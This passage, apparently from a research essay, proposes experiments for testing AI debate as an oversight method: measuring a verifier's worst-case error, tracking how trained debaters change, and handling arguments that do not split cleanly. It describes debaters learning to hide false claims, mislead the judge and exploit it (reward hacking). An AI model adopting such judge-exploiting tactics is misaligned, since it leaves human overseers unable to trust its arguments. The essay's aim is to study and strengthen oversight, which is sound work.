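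*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* addresses a similar problem with a single model. The model's answers can influence what the user asks next, so any limit on the error rate has to hold after every possible dialogue. A debate experiment can approximate this requirement by letting Alice study Bob's past mistakes and choose where to place the false leaf. The results should include both the error rate against this Alice and the average error rate.

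Measuring Bob's worst-case error rate requires fresh data. If his true error rate is 5% on each of 20 kinds of claim, and the experimenter tests each kind 100 times, the kind that looks worst will typically have a measured rate of about 9%. Testing that kind again would correct the estimate. But even a careful search finds only the weaknesses that this Alice can discover, and a more capable Alice might find more.

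### Debaters who learn from the verdicts

An error rate measured before training may change during training. Bob may get better at finding false claims, and Alice may get better at hiding them or misleading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate training slowed exploitation of the judge in mathematics, but Carro and colleagues note that debaters still learned to exploit it.

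The experimenter can save copies of both debaters throughout training and have the copies debate one another on new trees. If an untrained Bob is right 74% of the time against an untrained Alice but 60% against a trained one, Alice has become harder to beat. Training one pair of debaters with the programmed judge and another with the real judge would show how much of the change comes from exploiting the real judge's weaknesses, because the programmed judge has none.

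Debaters may also learn patterns in the generator's output. If every false leaf is off by ten, as in the wholesaler example, Bob can learn to look for that difference without checking the ledger. The generator should vary the size of the error, and the final test should use a kind of tree that the debaters haven't seen in training.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the one published attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, which ran into problems before depth became relevant. Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In the sample debate they published, a sub-claim had little to do with the claim it was supposed to support.

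Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not merely a result of model size. Their experiment can't establish this because the models were small, the largest was trained for only 120 iterations, and the labels came from other language models and were noisy. The trees were also shallow, and no test included deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou recommend starting with claims that a program can verify, which the generated trees would provide. If training still failed with perfect labels and larger models, their conclusion would be much more convincing.

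### Arguments that don't split cleanly

In the generated tree, a false parent always has a false child, but in a natural argument it may not. Alice might claim that a drug is safe because three trials found no serious side effects. If the trials lasted only a month, all three findings could be true and the drug could still be dangerous, so Bob would have no false child to name. If 3% of splits have a gap like this, about 17% of six-level arguments contain at least one.

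Barnes and Christiano had this problem in their experiments with people, so they added a question at each level about which answer the sub-claims support, where Bob could challenge the inference. An experimenter can test this remedy by having the program leave a gap in the inference in some trees and recording whether Bob challenges the inference or wrongly challenges a true sub-claim.

Ambiguity is another difficulty. When Alice says that the wholesaler "shipped" 511 items, she can count returned goods at one level and leave them out at the next. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question it later. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed, so it can't tailor its definition to the current dispute. Questioning the copy exposes inconsistent definitions, but someone still has to decide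 which definition was intended in the original question.

Even honest debaters may have trouble splitting a natural argument. Barnes and Christiano drew an honest argument for a physics problem about icebergs. It had more than 20 claims, but only one branch had reached a checkable leaf. They expected the honest side to lose if the judge assessed a particular claim, and thought it would need to go back and reorganise that part of the argument. A debater that must build the tree as well as search it can therefore fail in ways that the first version of the experiment excludes.

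The next version could let Alice write her own splits of claims whose truth the program can still calculate. Comparing Bob's error rate on these splits with his rate on the program's splits would show how much harder Alice's splits make his task. Software would be a more realistic test. An experimenter could plant a bug in a real program and have Alice defend the program while Bob looked for the bug. The experimenter would know where the bug was and could check most of the sub-claims by running each function. Many important questions, such as whether a policy will work, can't be checked this way, so people would have to label the sub-claims themselves, and some of the debaters' apparent mistakes would be errors in the labels.
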